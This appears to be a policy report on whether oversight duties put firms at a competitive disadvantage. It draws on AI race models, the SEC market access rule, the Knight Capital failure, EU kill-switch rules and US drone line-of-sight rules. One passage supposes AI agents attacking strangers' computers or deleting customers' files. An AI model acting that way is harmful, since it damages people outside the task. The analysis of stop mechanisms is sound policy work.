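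When n teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. If two teams with full enmity know the capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

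The model has no regulator. If a rule forced both teams to set s at 1, each would still win half the time, because the same amount comes off both scores. The risk of disaster would fall from 50% to zero, and each team's expected payoff would double, from 0.25 to 0.5. In this model, a common rule removes the whole disadvantage of caution, but only under the strong assumptions that every team is covered, nobody cheats and enough precaution makes the technology perfectly safe.

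A common rule isn't always an improvement. In the baseline model of *To regulate or not* (2019), teams choose in each round of development whether to follow precautions. Skipping them saves money and multiplies a team's speed by a factor s (a different quantity from Armstrong and colleagues' safety level), but may lead to a setback that wipes out the team's gains. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) use this model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* to ask when punishing unsafe teams does more harm than good.

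Suppose the final prize is much larger than any income along the way. Two unsafe teams reach it s times as fast as two safe ones, but keep it only with probability 1 − r, where r is the risk of a setback. Safety is jointly better when s × (1 − r) is below 1. An individual team is harder to persuade, because racing unsafely against a safe rival wins the whole prize instead of half. If teams tend to copy whoever does best, safety spreads without intervention only when 3 × s × (1 − r) is below 1. For teams that go 1.5 times as fast without precautions, this gives three ranges:

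- below a 33% risk of a setback, skipping precautions pays off for the teams collectively;
- between 33% and 78%, teams skip precautions although they would do better if all followed them;
- above 78%, teams follow precautions without being forced to.

Only the middle range resembles the payoff table. Below that range, an effective sanction on all unsafe conduct suppresses development that leaves the teams better off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. They propose instead letting teams promise to be safe and punishing only those that break the promise. Teams that promise take precautions with each other but not with a team that refuses, so refusing brings no lasting advantage in the middle range. When punishment is inefficient, some teams make the promise and cheat.

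The low-risk result depends heavily on the model's assumption that a setback harms only the team that took the risk. An AI agent that attacks a stranger's computers or deletes a customer's files harms other people, and counting those losses would make precautions worthwhile at lower levels of risk. The model gives a good reason to match the duty to the danger, but less reason to rely on voluntary promises where companies don't pay for the damage.

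*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) does include a shared danger, since a catastrophe at any of its three companies destroys the stakes of all three. Each company chooses how much of its computing capacity to spend on advancing from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5.

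Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the accumulated danger before a company will accept the delay. For a racing company the threshold is N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π, where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With Gan's figures this is 8.3% a month. Under a common rule on research spending the threshold is just r, or 0.25%, because all the companies arrive together and none loses its chance at the prize by delaying.

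In the main scenario, racing companies take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule extends this to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. Gan took the racing figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose κ to fit them, so they are not findings. If the risk from racing is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%. Under the rule that produces the 69 months, 0.06% of computing capacity goes to capability research, which is close to a halt. A rule that could delay arrival by at most a year would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe in the main scenario.

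Gan's comparison between one company's restraint and a common rule is more useful than the headline numbers. If one of the three companies cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% of capacity to 35%. The reduction in risk is 27% of what it would be if the rule bound all three.

Gan also tests what happens when every company must spend more on safety but can still choose its speed. Raising safety research from 5% to 25% of capacity lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, and the companies respond by racing faster. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk is 4%. Safety research isn't human oversight, so these numbers don't apply to a stop button, but the mechanism probably does. A mandate levels competition only on what it requires, so companies that all have to pause for approval can still compete by testing less or by letting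 their agents do more between pauses. Gan makes a similar point about the White House Accord, which provides for audits but lets each company choose its speed.

### Rules that bind only one layer

Often one company makes a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it into a product for a hospital or a bank. A rule that covers every company that adapts models may level competition among them but still make the product less safe.

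Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer that invests in an AI model's safety and performance, and a specialist that can then add more of each. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with both safety and performance, but each further improvement costs more than the last. In the simplest example, they split revenue equally and each adds 0.25 to safety, for a total of 0.5 on an arbitrary scale.

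Suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4, below its current 0.5. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 even if the developer contributes nothing to safety. With the example's costs and revenues, the developer earns more by contributing nothing. The specialist then does the minimum, and safety falls to 0.4.

Requirements for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, final safety doubles and each company earns about 17% more than without regulation. Both gain because the law commits each company to investment that the other wanted but couldn't otherwise rely on.

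In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a Fast Company Middle East article about the research, Laufer compares the backfiring rule to one that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers. A "weak" minimum here is one at or below the level that the companies would have reached anyway. Laufer also cautions that the model doesn't measure any existing law.

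The AI Act has a somewhat similar structure, since its override and stop duties bind the seller of a high-risk hiring tool but not the maker of the general-purpose model inside it. That might lead the model's maker to do less, depending partly on whether customers already pay for oversight. If they don't, neither company invests in oversight without a law, so there is no investment for a legal minimum to reduce. The theoretical model also assumes one developer and, in most of the analysis, one specialist. A developer that competes with others might lose specialists if it left them more work.

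### Fixed costs and thresholds

A common rule can also put small companies at a new disadvantage. If a kill switch costs 60 to build, a company that sells 100 units pays 0.6 per unit, while one that sells 10 pays 6. Han and colleagues mention the worry that heavy regulation keeps start-ups out and leaves a few large companies dominant. This worry is strongest for engineering, testing and legal work, which cost much the same at any scale. It is weaker for human review, because a company with a tenth of the decisions needs roughly a tenth of the reviewers.

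Having fewer companies would not necessarily increase the danger. In Gan's main calculations, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies and 75% with three, and Armstrong and colleagues mostly find that additional teams raise the risk. Neither model includes what customers lose from having fewer sellers to choose from, so neither gives much reason to welcome small companies closing.

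Legislators can exempt small companies, as the AI Kill Switch Act's $500 million revenue threshold would, but an exemption gives companies an incentive to stay below the threshold. Suppose the duty costs $20 million a year and a company makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue. After crossing the threshold, it would need another $100 million of revenue to earn back that cost. A company that could grow to $550 million would therefore make more money by staying just under $500 million, perhaps by delaying a product or turning customers away. Phasing in the duty gradually above the threshold would weaken that incentive.

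How companies respond to a threshold depends partly on what it measures. Laufer and colleagues note in an earlier version of their paper that some bills set thresholds for developers by computation and others by spending. A company near a computation limit might train a slightly smaller model, and one near a spending limit might look for cheaper computing.

If the law requires human review of each decision, exempting small companies also lets them undercut a large rival on every unit, because the large company must pay for more reviews as it sells more.

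## What happened when trading firms had to install pre-trade controls and kill switches?

Since 2011, a market-access rule has required brokers in the United States to run automated checks on orders before they reach a stock exchange, wherever the client is based. The checks take time, and in the fastest kinds of trading a few hundred microseconds (millionths of a second) can decide who gets the trade. Trading firms can also move more easily than most businesses, since their main assets are software and a fairly small staff. If an oversight duty were to push any industry abroad, high-speed trading would be a likely candidate.

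### Naked access and the cost of a check

Only registered brokers can be members of an American stock exchange, so everyone else has to trade through a broker, and the exchange identifies each order by the broker's code. By 2010, some clients were using their broker's code with hardly any involvement from the broker. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the country's securities markets, described these arrangements when it adopted new rules that November (SEC, 2010). Clients with "direct market access" sent orders through the broker's systems, while clients with "sponsored access" sent them straight to the exchange. Sponsored access was called "naked" when nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange.

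The broker was legally responsible for everything that happened under its code, but with naked access it might not know what a client was doing and could not stop it. Some brokers relied on their clients' assurances that they had controls of their own. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, compared naked access to lending your car to an unlicensed friend and letting them drive alone, according to Themis Trading's *More Academic Evidence That High Quote Rates Hurt Market Quality* (2013), a post on a broker's blog.

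Clients wanted naked access mostly for speed. Suppose shares are on sale at $20.01 when news makes them worth $20.03, and two funds try to buy them. One fund's order waits 100 microseconds while the broker's software checks it against the fund's credit limit. The other fund's order skips the check and buys the shares before the first fund can. A broker that insisted on checks could expect to lose its fastest clients to a broker that didn't, much as the seller of the cautious AI agent loses customers who have a deadline.

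Other people bore part of the risk from a trading client's faulty algorithm. The SEC gave the example of one that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The losses could bankrupt the client's broker and spread to firms that had never dealt with the client.

### What the market access rule requires

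The SEC's answer was Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule. It bans naked access by requiring every broker with access to an exchange to have controls that are "reasonably designed" to do the following:

- **Limit exposure.** The broker sets a credit limit for each client and a capital limit for its own trading. Its software must reject any order that would exceed the limit.
- **Catch errors.** The software must reject orders whose price or size is out of line, and orders that look like duplicates. The SEC's example is a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 and types in 2 shares at $2,000.
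- **Enforce other trading rules.** The broker must block orders in securities that it or the client may not trade, restrict the system to authorised people, and send its surveillance staff an immediate report of each trade.

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these controls, so a client can't supply its own. The main exception is that a client that is also a registered broker can take over particular checks if it is better placed to do them. At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

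The credit limit is the most demanding of the automated checks, because it depends on everything else the client is doing. The broker has to count orders when the client enters them, although it can discount them using a model of how many usually result in trades. It also has to either keep a running total of the client's orders across exchanges or divide the limit among the exchanges. If it divides the limit, a client with a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges gets $200,000 at each, and can't use credit left over at one to trade more at another.

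None of these requirements makes a person approve each order. People choose the limits, watch the reports and review the system each year, while software decides which orders to block. Baum and Laux's "gate", a reviewer who must approve every action, would be unworkable in a market where one algorithm can send 1,000 orders a second. The rule also doesn't mention a kill switch. A hard credit limit does part of the same job by blocking new orders once the client reaches it, but it doesn't cancel orders already waiting at the exchange.

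The SEC closed a loophole in the rule before adopting it. Shares also trade outside exchanges, on alternative trading systems. These private venues match buyers with sellers and can admit subscribers that aren't brokers. Under the first draft, a hedge fund could have subscribed to such a venue and sent it orders that no broker had checked. Nine of the 47 comment letters addressed these subscribers, and none argued for exempting them. The final rule makes the broker that runs the venue responsible for checking non-broker subscribers' orders.

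Some commenters wanted the exchanges to run the checks, so that all orders on an exchange would be treated the same. The SEC let brokers use exchanges' tools but kept the brokers responsible for the checks. It argued that imposing the same duties on all venues would reduce the potential for regulatory arbitrage, meaning arbitrage between American venues with different rules. It also expected little extra cost for brokers that already managed their risks prudently. If that was right, the rule mainly raised costs for less prudent brokers that had been undercutting them.

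### What the credit check did to the market

The rule took effect in stages, with checks on individual orders compulsory from 14 July 2011 and checks against credit and capital limits from 30 November. A-Team Insight's *Not Much Ado About …*, a trade blog post from 14 July, reported less fuss than expected and guessed that most firms had found a way to comply. It added "whatever compliance means" because the rule was vague.

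Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, treated the November date as a natural experiment, an outside change that lets researchers compare behaviour before and after it. They studied 120 stocks (40 each of large, medium and small) over the 80 trading days from October 2011 to January 2012. For each measure of trading, they estimated the change after 30 November, controlling for differences between stocks, movements in price and volatility, and any steady trend over the four months.

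Their main interest was adverse selection, which is what a trader loses by dealing with someone better informed or faster. The losses usually fall on market makers, who post prices at which they will buy and sell and earn the spread between the two. In the earlier example, the market maker still offering shares at $20.01 lost two cents on each one. Market makers who expect such losses widen their spreads to cover them, so ordinary investors pay for the fast traders' profits.

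*Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* measures adverse selection by "price impact", which is how far the market price moves against the market maker in the seconds after a trade. The "effective spread" is what the other party pays relative to the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. The "realised spread" is the effective spread minus the price impact, which is the part the market maker keeps. The figures below come from the paper's Internet Appendix, with the percentage changes in the number of quotes and trades converted from logarithms.

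| Measure | Change after 30 November 2011 |
| --- | --- |
| Quotes posted | down about 24% |
| Trades | down about 15% |
| Share of trades that hit a new quote after 100 to 200 microseconds | down 2.1 percentage points |
| Share of trades that took more than 900 microseconds | up 2.5 percentage points |
| Price impact after five seconds | down 0.005% of the share price |
| Effective spread | down 0.004% of the share price |
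| Realised spread | no significant change |

The reductions in cost look small in absolute terms because trading was already cheap. The price impact after five seconds averaged 0.0365% of the share price and fell by roughly 14%. The effective spread averaged 0.0671% and fell by roughly 6%, or about a fifth of a cent per share. Small companies' stocks benefited more than large companies' stocks.

Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the checks delayed orders and forced some strategies that depended on speed out of the market, which gave market makers more time to correct their prices before anyone could exploit them. The quote data fit this explanation. Under the rule, a slightly larger share of Nasdaq quote changes came within a millisecond of a trade on another exchange, and fewer took longer than 100 milliseconds. One likely reason market makers became quicker, even though the rule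 covered them too, is that withdrawing a quote adds no exposure and so shouldn't need a credit check.

Because the realised spread didn't change, market makers seem to have passed the whole benefit on to the people they traded with. Oversight did cost some fast traders money, but a good part of what they lost had come from other investors. Slower orders improved the market as a whole. A slower AI agent, however, delays its user without necessarily benefiting anyone else.

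### How far to trust the result

A difference between two months and the next two could easily have another cause, such as the end of the year or a general calming of the market. The same analysis for 30 November 2012, when no rule changed, showed no significant effect. With the two years combined, the fall in price impact unique to 2011 was 0.004% at five seconds, slightly less than the main estimate, and 0.002% at one second, half the main estimate. Adding the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, changed the results very little.

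They also compared 80 of the medium and small American stocks with 80 Canadian stocks of similar size that didn't trade in the United States. Daily trades per stock fell by 1,059 in the American group, from an average of several thousand, and hardly changed in the Canadian group. An estimate of the spread based on daily prices fell in both countries, by 0.26 percentage points in the United States and 0.09 in Canada. So about a third of the American improvement on that cruder measure may have had causes other than the rule.

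Price impact did not fall when checks on individual orders became mandatory in July, and if anything it rose slightly. Brokers may already have been running those checks, as the SEC had suggested many were. A requirement that most companies already meet can't slow them down much, so the November provision is better evidence of what happens when a requirement is a real burden.

An early draft of the study reported larger effects. According to Themis Trading, a longtime critic of high-speed trading, the draft found that effective spreads fell by 9.6% and presented the ban mainly as evidence that very rapid quoting harms markets. Themis called this proof. The published version gives more weight to the delay itself. The result is still in the same direction, but the change in emphasis is a reason not to rely on any single figure.

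The study's main limitation on the question of relocation is that it measured activity in American stocks without tracking the firms behind it. The "exit" of fast strategies is an inference from fewer trades and slower reactions. Some strategies may have shut down, and others may have moved to futures, currencies or foreign shares. One possible sign of relocation is that quotes in the Canadian stocks rose by about 3,400 per stock per day, while quotes in the matched American stocks fell by about 18,500. Even if displaced American strategies caused all of that rise, it would equal less than a fifth of the American decline, and trading in the Canadian stocks didn't rise significantly. Other foreign markets could have absorbed more of the lost activity.

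### Did brokers gain at their clients' expense?

Some clients thought the rule would make competition less equal. Adam Afshar ran Hyde Park Global Investments, a firm that used AI to trade. Markets Media's *Market Access Rule Debated* reports that he argued the rule could create a "two-tier market" in which brokers traded fast and their customers traded slower. A broker that trades for itself competes with its clients, and under this rule it runs the checks that slow them down.

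The SEC had heard a version of this worry from one commenter, who asked it not to favour brokers' own trading over their customers'. Others wanted it to regulate only naked access. The SEC applied the checks to brokers' own orders as well. Otherwise, brokers could have kept the speed of unchecked trading after their clients lost it, and Afshar would clearly have been right.

His complaint still has some force. A broker can tune its software to suit its own strategies, but a client has to accept whatever delay the broker's system adds. To reduce that delay, the client can look for a faster broker, or it can register as a broker and become a member of the exchange. Registering gives it control of its own checks but also makes it responsible for them, so it joins the regulated group. A large trading firm can bear the expense more easily than a small one.

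The study doesn't separate brokers from clients, so it can't show whether competition shifted in the brokers' favour. The unchanged realised spread is mild evidence against a large shift, since market makers with less competition would probably have kept more of the savings. Many market makers are brokers trading for themselves, though the two groups aren't the same.

Firms also began to compete on how quickly they could run the required checks. Markets Media describes hedge funds trying to make their checks thorough without losing speed, and a software company, Kx Systems, promoting a faster database. This is roughly what should happen when every firm has the same duty. But a fast check may also be a poor one, and a regulator can't easily tell from outside the firm.

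### Knight Capital

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, eight months after the credit and capital provision took effect. Knight was one of the largest traders of American shares and had to comply with the rule because it was a registered broker. The SEC published the findings of its investigation in October 2013.

Knight was updating the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using years before, and the update reused the signal that had once switched that function on. When the market opened, the old code began sending orders and did not stop once it had filled the customers' requests. In trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than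 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares that it had sold but did not own.

A capital limit is meant to stop this. Any one of the small orders might have passed a check on its price and size, but within minutes the total was far too large. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Its main monitoring tool relied on employees watching a screen and sent no automatic alerts. Before the market opened, Knight's system had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but the emails weren't designed as warnings and nobody acted on them.

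The company also had no clear plan for stopping its own software. While the losses mounted, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and the old function then started on those servers too. A well-tested kill switch would have saved Knight several hundred million dollars that morning.

In its first case under the market access rule, the SEC found that Knight had broken the rule. Among other failings, Knight's reviews were inadequate, and its chief executive's certification didn't say what the rule required. Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. Its shareholders had already suffered far more, because the company needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with a competitor, Getco, the following year.

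Larger fines alone might not have prevented this. The penalty was under 3% of the loss, so the risk of such a loss gave Knight's managers a much stronger reason than the SEC's rule did to want limits that worked. They seem to have believed that their controls were adequate, and the threat of a fine does little to deter a company that breaks a rule by mistake. Somebody has to test the controls under realistic conditions to catch that kind of failure. California's proposal to have independent organisations test AI developers' shutdown protocols addresses this problem more directly than a higher penalty would.

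One spectacular failure doesn't show that the rule was useless, since nobody can count the accidents that other firms' limits prevented. Most brokers probably did install some kind of control, because the trading data show that orders slowed down. But firms can appear to compete on equal terms in the data even when some of their controls don't work.

Enforcement continued at a moderate level. Bashur and Eckert (2021), in *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, put total fines in the rule's first decade at about $80 million, or $8 million a year for the whole industry. They complained that firms had to work out what the rule meant from enforcement cases and informal guidance. The threat of such fines alone probably wasn't enough to make large trading firms comply. Firms also risked losing their registration and, as Knight's shareholders had found, a great deal of their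 own money.

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, has lasted. In June 2026 the SEC proposed substantial deregulation of the stock market that would barely change it. *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) would abolish Rule 611, which generally stops a trading venue from completing a trade at a worse price than one on display elsewhere. Brokers that forward orders between venues to comply with Rule 611 are exempt from most of the market access rule, since another broker has just checked the same orders. That exemption would end along with Rule 611, while a similar one for options would remain. The credit limits, error checks and annual review would stay as they are, and if anything, the full rule would apply to slightly more brokers. The SEC complained at length in the same document about the cost and complexity of Rule 611, so its decision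 to leave the pre-trade controls alone suggests that the industry has no serious grievance about them.

### Germany acts before its neighbours

The American rule covered an entire, very large market at once. Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act is a harder test because Germany's neighbours had no equivalent law when it took effect on 15 May 2013. EU governments were still negotiating the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), which would later introduce similar rules across the EU.

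Firms that traded only with their own money had mostly been able to operate without a licence. The Act required those that used high-frequency methods on a German trading venue to get one, whether they were members of the venue or traded through a member's connection. A firm with an investment licence from elsewhere in the EU could rely on that licence, but the requirement applied to an unlicensed firm in London or Chicago even if it had no office in Germany. Licensed firms had to have limits on their trading systems and safeguards against faulty orders.

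The Act also required exchanges to limit the ratio of orders to trades and to charge extra for excessive use of their systems. A firm that sends 10,000 orders and completes 100 trades has a ratio of 100 to 1. High-speed traders often have high ratios because they keep cancelling and replacing their quotes as prices change, so a strict limit would affect how they trade. Finally, traders had to flag each order generated by an algorithm and identify the algorithm. The flag lets a supervisor trace a flood of strange orders to its source, though it doesn't stop them.

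Trading volume at Eurex, the derivatives exchange near Frankfurt, fell mostly before the Act and later partly recovered. It dropped from about 2 billion contracts in 2011 to about 1.7 billion in 2012, then to roughly 1.5 billion in 2014. By 2015 it was back to about 1.7 billion, with the Act still in force. Critics had forecast that trading would leave Eurex, but volume would not have recovered this way if the business had left for good.

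However, the totals are too coarse to rule out smaller effects. Derivatives trading depends heavily on interest rates and on how nervous investors are, so larger changes in trading could hide a small loss caused by the Act. Some fast firms might also have left while others took over their business. That would matter to the firms, and perhaps to the quality of the market, but it would not be the migration that critics had predicted.

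Eurex was also harder to replace than other German venues. Its best-known contracts, such as futures on German government bonds, trade overwhelmingly on Eurex itself, and traders want to be where the other traders are. A firm that disliked the new rules couldn't easily buy the same contracts in London. It could buy German shares there, because London platforms traded them too and the Act covered only venues in Germany. Leakage would therefore be most likely to appear in shares, which the Eurex volumes don't cover. At most, the Eurex figures show that a national law did not drive trading away from a venue that was hard to replace.

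### Kill switches across the European Union

MiFID II removed much of the difference between Germany's rules and its neighbours' when it began to apply on 3 January 2018. London was still in the EU then, so a firm could not avoid the new duties by trading German shares there. Markets Media had reported years earlier that the directive would require firms offering electronic access to prevent their clients from exceeding trading and credit limits, much as the American rule did.

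The detailed duties are in regulatory technical standard 6 (RTS 6), which goes further than Rule 15c3-5 by requiring a kill switch. A firm that uses trading algorithms must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it is connected to. It must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Otherwise it could only stop everything, which it might hesitate to do when most of its business is running normally.

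Cancelling open orders would have done little for Knight, because its orders became trades almost immediately. RTS 6 deals with that problem separately by requiring firms to set price limits, maximum order sizes and a cap on the number of messages, and to count how many times a strategy has repeated itself. After a set number of repetitions, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff switches it back on. This is one of the few points where the regulation requires a human decision before trading can continue.

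The regulation also requires real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds of the triggering event, and an annual self-assessment. Firms that let clients trade through their systems must apply controls to the clients' orders as well. Trading venues have their own kill switches under a companion regulation, so an exchange can cancel a member's orders if the member can't.

The two layers are useful because they fail in different ways. A firm knows its own strategies and can stop one algorithm without stopping the others, but its kill switch may run on the same faulty system as its trading. The exchange knows much less about what the firm is trying to do, but a bug in the firm's software can't disable the exchange's switch.

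Britain kept RTS 6 in domestic law when it left the EU's single market at the end of 2020, so a firm that traded in both London and Frankfurt still faced the same basic requirement in each. Britain and the EU can now amend their versions separately, and differences in testing or paperwork may grow. Those differences would matter to compliance departments, but a firm would have a reason to move its trading only if one side dropped a control that slowed orders or blocked profitable ones.

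### Why moving doesn't help much

A fund in Singapore that trades Apple shares on Nasdaq has to go through a broker's checks, just as a fund in New York does. Any market-access rule works this way, but exchanges strengthen the effect in a few ways that other markets may not.

Every order must pass through an organisation the regulator already knows. The SEC can pursue the registered broker whose code is on the order, so it doesn't have to find a trading firm in another country or persuade a foreign court to cooperate. The broker could lose its licence, which gives it a reason to refuse clients who won't accept the checks. Regulators are also more likely to detect a violation than in most industries, because exchanges record each order.

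Traders are also reluctant to leave a busy exchange, because at a venue with laxer rules they would find fewer people to trade with and usually pay a wider spread. Distance is another obstacle for high-speed firms, which place their computers close to the exchange's. A firm that moved far enough away to escape the market would lose much more than 100 microseconds.

Some trading can still avoid the checks. Instead of sending an order to an exchange, an investor can make a private contract with a bank, with a payout that depends on a share's price. The bank will often buy the shares to protect itself, though, and that order goes through the checks. Brokers can also fill customers' orders themselves without using an exchange or an alternative trading system, which puts some trading outside the rule's definition of market access. By the SEC's count, 225 brokers did this or made markets off the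 exchanges in January 2026. This isn't a new form of naked access, because the broker necessarily sees the order.

A trader can also leave the regulated market and use the same skills to trade another product. Some of the fast strategies that disappeared from American stocks may have moved this way. A rule that covers trading on one exchange can't stop this, and it arguably doesn't need to, because a trader who has left no longer endangers that exchange.

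The comparison with AI is closest where a company sells through a gatekeeper that a regulator can hold responsible. An AI agent that customers reach over the internet may not pass through anything like an exchange, and a downloaded model doesn't. The trading rules also required software checks and a way to stop trading, which are cheaper kinds of oversight. No regulator required a person to approve each order, so we can't tell from the trading record whether firms would have stayed under such a rule.

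## Did line-of-sight rules push drone delivery out of the United States?

Since 2016, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has generally required a person to watch each small commercial drone throughout its flight. This takes far more human attention than the trading rules, which left the checking to software. Amazon moved some of its drone testing abroad while it waited for permission to fly without a watcher. Its American deliveries began years later than it had hoped, but by 2026 they far outnumbered its deliveries in Britain, where the regulator had let it test more freely.

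### A pilot for every flight

The line-of-sight rule is in Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers drones under 55 pounds. eCFR's *Part 107* (2016) requires the pilot to be able to see the drone without binoculars or a camera, well enough to know its position, altitude and direction and to look out for other aircraft. A visual observer can do the watching, but the pilot must still be able to see the drone, so posting observers along the route wouldn't extend its range. The pilot must also be able to direct the drone, and nobody may fly or watch more than one at a time.

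The pilot is a switch in Baum and Laux's sense, since the drone can follow a programmed route unless the pilot steps in. But the rule still requires the pilot's full attention throughout the flight.

The FAA has a decent safety reason for the line-of-sight rule. According to its *There's More to VLOS Than Meets the Eye*, helicopter pilots find it very hard to spot a drone in time to avoid it, even when they know drones are flying nearby. The drone's pilot therefore has to be the one who spots the other aircraft.

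Line-of-sight rules restrict delivery more than most other drone uses. A wedding photographer stays near the drone anyway, but a delivery drone has to travel to the customer. If a pilot can follow a small drone for half a mile, a delivery site can serve less than one square mile. Amazon's current model, the MK30, can reach customers 7.5 miles away, according to FLYING's *Amazon Reverses Course on Italy Drone Delivery*. At that range, each site can serve about 177 square miles.

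Limiting each pilot to one drone also raises labour costs. The MK30 cruises at about 73 mph, so a 15-mile round trip takes roughly a quarter of an hour, including take-off and the drop. A pilot flying one drone can therefore complete four trips an hour. At a hypothetical wage of $40 an hour, the pilot adds $10 to the cost of each delivery. If the same pilot supervised ten drones, that would fall to $1. Amazon charges American customers at most $4.99 for a drone delivery, according to ABC News' *Amazon will expand drone delivery to 500 US cities and towns* (2026), so the one-drone limit could make the service unprofitable even without the limit on range.

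The FAA can waive the line-of-sight rule for a company that shows it can fly safely beyond line of sight, and businesses use such waivers for work like inspecting power lines. But the regulations don't allow that waiver for flights that carry other people's property for payment. To make paid deliveries beyond line of sight, a company has had to become an air carrier under Part 135, rules meant for small airlines and charter companies. Part 107 doesn't apply to air carriers, but a Part 135 certificate doesn't by itself permit flight beyond line of sight, so the company needs separate approval for that.

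Part 107 applies to flights in the United States, whoever operates them. A company can run its test flights in another country and use the results in the United States, but it can't make drone deliveries to a customer in Texas without flying there. The rule could therefore push testing abroad, but not American deliveries.

### Amazon's tests abroad

Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, announced its drone delivery service, Prime Air, in 2013 and estimated that it could start within four or five years, according to Exame's *Amazon, Walmart e Uber querem que seu próximo pacote chegue voando* (2026). In July 2014 Amazon asked the FAA for permission to test outdoors near Seattle. It was still waiting that December, when Paul Misener, its vice president for public policy, wrote that without approval Amazon would be "forced to continue expanding our Prime Air R&D footprint abroad". *Upset with regulations,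 Amazon warns it could move drone tests abroad* (2014), a Reuters report in Fortune, also reports that outdoor tests had already begun in other countries and that Amazon said it would rather keep the work in the United States. The government had set up six test sites, but Amazon called it impractical to rely on them alone.

In early 2015 the FAA approved one Amazon drone for testing under tight restrictions. Within days, Amazon's Misener told a Senate hearing that the company no longer tested that model and was already flying more advanced ones abroad, according to Atherton's *Amazon, Eager To Get Drones In The Air, Hates FAA’s Regulations*. One of the test sites was in British Columbia. The Canadian tests mostly covered basic functions, such as avoiding obstacles and coping with a lost connection, according to Engadget's *Amazon tests courier drones in Canada to avoid US hassles*.

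The largest step came in July 2016, a month after the FAA published Part 107. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) gave Amazon permission to fly beyond line of sight in rural and suburban areas, to test obstacle-avoiding sensors, and to have one person operate several highly automated drones. Part 107 prohibited flying beyond line of sight and having one person operate several drones without special permission. McNabb (2016) wrote in *New Deal* that Prime Air had "given up on the U.S. for now".

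That was an exaggeration. Quartz's *Amazon is going to Britain for drone testing the US won't allow* reported that American testing would continue and that only certain operations were moving. Amazon was also advertising dozens of American engineering and research jobs for the project when it sent its 2014 letter. Nobody has published a count of its test flights by country, so we can't measure how much testing moved abroad, but some clearly did because of American regulation.

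It is less clear that the line-of-sight rule was the main cause. Part 107 didn't exist in 2014 and 2015, and Amazon complained mostly about how long the FAA took to answer. The rule better explains Amazon's agreement with Britain, but Britain had a line-of-sight rule too. Quartz notes that the CAA's code told pilots to keep their drones in sight at all times, and that the agency seemed to have made an exception for Amazon outside crowded urban areas. So the two countries had similar rules for ordinary pilots, and the tests went to Britain, which made exceptions sooner.

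Companies also moved in the other direction. That same month Flirtey, an Australian company, delivered food by drone in Reno under close FAA supervision. Quartz describes it as the first commercial drone delivery in the United States.

### Google in Australia and Zipline in Rwanda

Google tested delivery drones in rural Queensland in 2014. Australia had regulated commercial drones since 2002, while the United States was only beginning to grant individual exemptions, so regulation is a plausible reason for going there. Empty farmland also helped, but Google could have found that in the United States. The drone business later became Wing, a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet, and opened a commercial service in Canberra in April 2019. That same month, the FAA gave Wing the first American air-carrier certificate for drones. The Canberra deliveries went to Australians, so they weren't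 business that had moved from the United States. The United States may have lost the early testing and some of the experience that came with it.

Zipline, a Californian company, began flying blood to rural hospitals in Rwanda in October 2016, but kept designing and building its aircraft in California. Local demand explains the choice of Rwanda better than American rules do. Rwanda is hilly and its rural roads were slow. Blood also spoils, so it is wasteful for a small hospital to stock every type. Rwanda's government wanted a national service and was willing to pay for one. American rules may have contributed, since they would have made the same flights very difficult at home. But most American hospitals can get blood by road in reasonable time, so Zipline would probably have looked for its first large customer somewhere like Rwanda even if it had been completely free to fly in the United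 States.

### Deliveries grow in the United States

The FAA began issuing exemptions for flight beyond line of sight in 2023, according to a timeline in its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026). Amazon, which had been a certified air carrier since 2020, got permission in 2024.

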